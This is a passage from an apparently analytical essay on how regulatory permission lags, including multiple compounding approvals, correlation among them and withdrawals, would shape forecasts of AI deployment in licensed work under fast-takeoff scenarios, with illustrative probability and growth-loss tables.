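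Regulators can therefore use standing authority to bar AI from a road as quickly as they can use it to allow AI there. The department needed only to identify a hazard to impose the bar, but Waymo must show that it has fixed the problem before the department lifts it. The bar has no end date, so a forecast for driverless freight or taxis needs an estimate of how often permission will be withdrawn as well as when it will be granted.

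### Which parts of the delay AI could shorten

AI can already draft legal text and summarise public comments quickly. Shulman expects it to provide unlimited cheap legal help with paperwork, as well as advice that helps officials adapt. This could shorten the time it takes to write a rule, and perhaps to review an application.

But drafting was a small part of most historical lags. The European Commission took more than eight months to propose the EU's emergency regulation on renewable energy permits, so an AI system that wrote the regulation overnight would not have removed most of the delay.

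Earlier recognition could save more time. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagines how trustworthy AI advisers might have changed the response to COVID-19. They would have warned leaders about the harm of blocking independent tests, pressed for human challenge trials and pointed out when a committee was putting off a decision until after the weekend. Officials who followed advice that everyone trusted would also have faced less blame if it went wrong.

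His host, Rob Wiblin, objects that politics is about power as well as knowledge. A president who wanted a vaccine before an election could ask how to speed it up, and his opponents could ask how to slow it down. Similarly, a medical association could use cheap lawyers to challenge a new rule in court as easily as an agency could use them to write it.

Some steps take a fixed time however good the advice is. Legislatures must find a majority, and an agency may have to wait 30 days before a rule takes effect. Courts could use AI to read briefs faster, but judges would still need to hear both sides. Shulman himself points out that elections every four or five years would poorly suit an economy that changed as much between elections as Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution. If AI speeds up technology much more than it speeds up votes, legal steps will account for a growing share of the total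 delay even if they take fewer days.

### The last of five permissions

Most useful activities depend on more than one rule. An AI system that diagnosed patients and prescribed drugs might need approval as a medical device, a change to the state's licensing law, the right to prescribe, payment from Medicare and permission to use patients' records. It could not fully start work until all five were in place.

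Suppose each of the five permissions has a lognormal lag with a median of 30 days and a spread, σ, of 1.2. These round numbers are illustrative, but they fall in the range of the estimates for existing powers. If *F(t)* is the chance that one permission has arrived by day *t*, and the lags are independent, the chance that all five have arrived is *F(t)*⁵. That chance reaches one half when *F(t)* is 0.5^(1/5), or about 0.87. On a normal curve, 87% of cases lie below 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, so the median wait for the last permission is 30 × e^(1.2 × 1.13), or about 116 days.

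The delay almost quadruples even though no single permission takes longer. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of permissions, then adds a 10% chance that each one never arrives.

| Permissions needed | Median days to the last, if all arrive | Chance that at least one never arrives | Median days, allowing for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 35 |
| 2 | 58 | 19% | 78 |
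| 5 | 116 | 41% | 274 |
| 10 | 181 | 65% | None |

If an activity needs five permissions, and each independently has a 90% chance of eventually being granted, the chance of getting all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The activity stays blocked in the other 41% of cases. With ten permissions, the chance of getting them all falls to 35%, so the activity will probably stay blocked even though each permission is likely to be granted.

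One slow permission can matter more than several quick ones. If one of the five permissions needs a new law, the median for the whole set rises from 116 to about 220 days. This assumes that new laws take a median of 144 days with a spread of 1.5, as estimated from the historical cases. If all five need new laws, the median for the set rises to about 783 days, though a legislature could shorten that considerably by changing several rules in one act.

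The calculation so far assumes that permissions arrive independently, which is unrealistic because one emergency may loosen many rules at once. The next table keeps the 30-day median but lets the arrival times be correlated. At a correlation of 0 they are independent, and at 1 all the permissions arrive on the same day. The last column again gives each rule a 10% chance of holding permanently, and applies the same correlation to those outcomes. The other columns assume that every permission eventually arrives.

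| Correlation | Median days to the last of five | Chance that all five arrive within 30 days | Chance that at least one never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | 3% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 56 | 29% | 21% |
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 10% |

A quick general opening is much more likely if the permissions it needs are correlated. The historical record suggests that their timing is highly correlated, as with the federal waivers after Hurricane Katrina, but that whether each rule changes at all is much less so, as in the contrast between doctors' licences and nurses' powers in 2020. If AI follows that pattern, 116 days is probably too long an estimate for the permissions that do arrive, but a figure nearer 41% than 10% is about right for the chance that a missing permission blocks the activity. The 10% is itself only an assumption, and it looks low for rules on who may practise medicine.

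By Shulman's argument about permissive countries, an investor whose activity can move abroad needs only the first of several governments to act. If five countries each need a new law and act independently, with the same median of 144 days, the median wait for the first is about 26 days. This probably overstates the benefit of choice, because countries watch each other and often act together, and because a factory still needs power, workers and a port. It also assumes that each country would eventually change its law.

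### Legal lags and a takeoff measured in months

Whether these lags count as long or short depends on how fast AI progresses. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that capabilities increase greatly within months or a few years. In *AI 2027*, the scenario it supports, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

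By November the same group had shortened its forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the research organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's own contribution is a 1.7-fold speed-up.

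The forecasters published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors. As recently as August, the one who expected the fastest progress gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A revision of a year or more in three months is larger than most waiver lags, so for many questions the main uncertainty is still when the technology will arrive.

Legal lags hardly affect the takeoff itself, because an AI company does not need a professional licence to let a model write code or design experiments on its own computers. The rules that do affect it concern chips, electricity and data centres, and they matter less if the takeoff is driven by software than if it needs ever more hardware.

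The lag matters much more for forecasts about licensed work on a near date. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that AI able to do a doctor's job arrives before 2028 and that some jurisdiction's law lets it do that job by the end of 2028. The forecaster could use 50% for the technology, the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues, and treat its arrival as the trigger. If 30% of rules never change, the historical estimates give a 68% chance of relaxation within a year under an existing power and 51% if a new law is needed. Because the law would have at least a year to change, the combined chance is at least 34% with an existing power and 26% with a new law, compared with 50% if the law were no obstacle.

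By the end of 2035, the chance of relaxation would be about 70% for a rule that can be relaxed under an existing power and 68% for one that needs a new law. The two figures are close because eight years is long enough for nearly every rule that is going to change. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the share of rules that are never relaxed, rather than on the length of the lag. The 30% used for that share may be too high over such a long period, because ordinary lawmaking could also remove a rule that no crisis had moved.

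Multiplying the two chances assumes they are independent, and they may not be. A government alarmed enough to rewrite its medical laws in weeks might also be alarmed enough to restrict the AI. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues leaves out a deliberate slowdown, though they urge governments and companies to adopt one.

If growth were very fast, each day of delay would mean more lost output. The next table compares the output of a hypothetical economy that must wait for permission before it can grow at all with that of a rival that got permission at once. The growth rates range from ordinary ones, through the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, to the much faster doublings that Shulman and his host discuss.

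| Growth once permitted | 30-day lag | 116-day lag | 783-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.2% behind | 1% behind | 6% behind |
| 30% a year | 2% behind | 8% behind | 43% behind |
| Doubling every year | 6% behind | 20% behind | 77% behind |
| Doubling every 60 days | 29% behind | 74% behind | Over 99% behind |

At ordinary growth rates, even a two-year lag causes only a modest loss, which helps explain why governments put up with slow rules. At the growth rate in the table's bottom row, a month's delay would cost more than most recessions, and it is hard to believe a government would tolerate a lag of 783 days while a rival pulled ahead. The historical lags all come from economies with growth rates near the top row, so they may be too long for the bottom row.

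The table also exaggerates the law's effect, because no economy depends entirely on a single set of permissions. Firms would first use AI in work that needs no licence, and they could order machines and train staff while the legislature debated. If a factory takes 11 months to build and the builder can start at once, a 116-day lag in the permit to run it adds no delay, but it adds all 116 days if a bank will not lend until the permit arrives. For software that a hospital could switch on the morning after a waiver, the law could account for nearly all of the delay.
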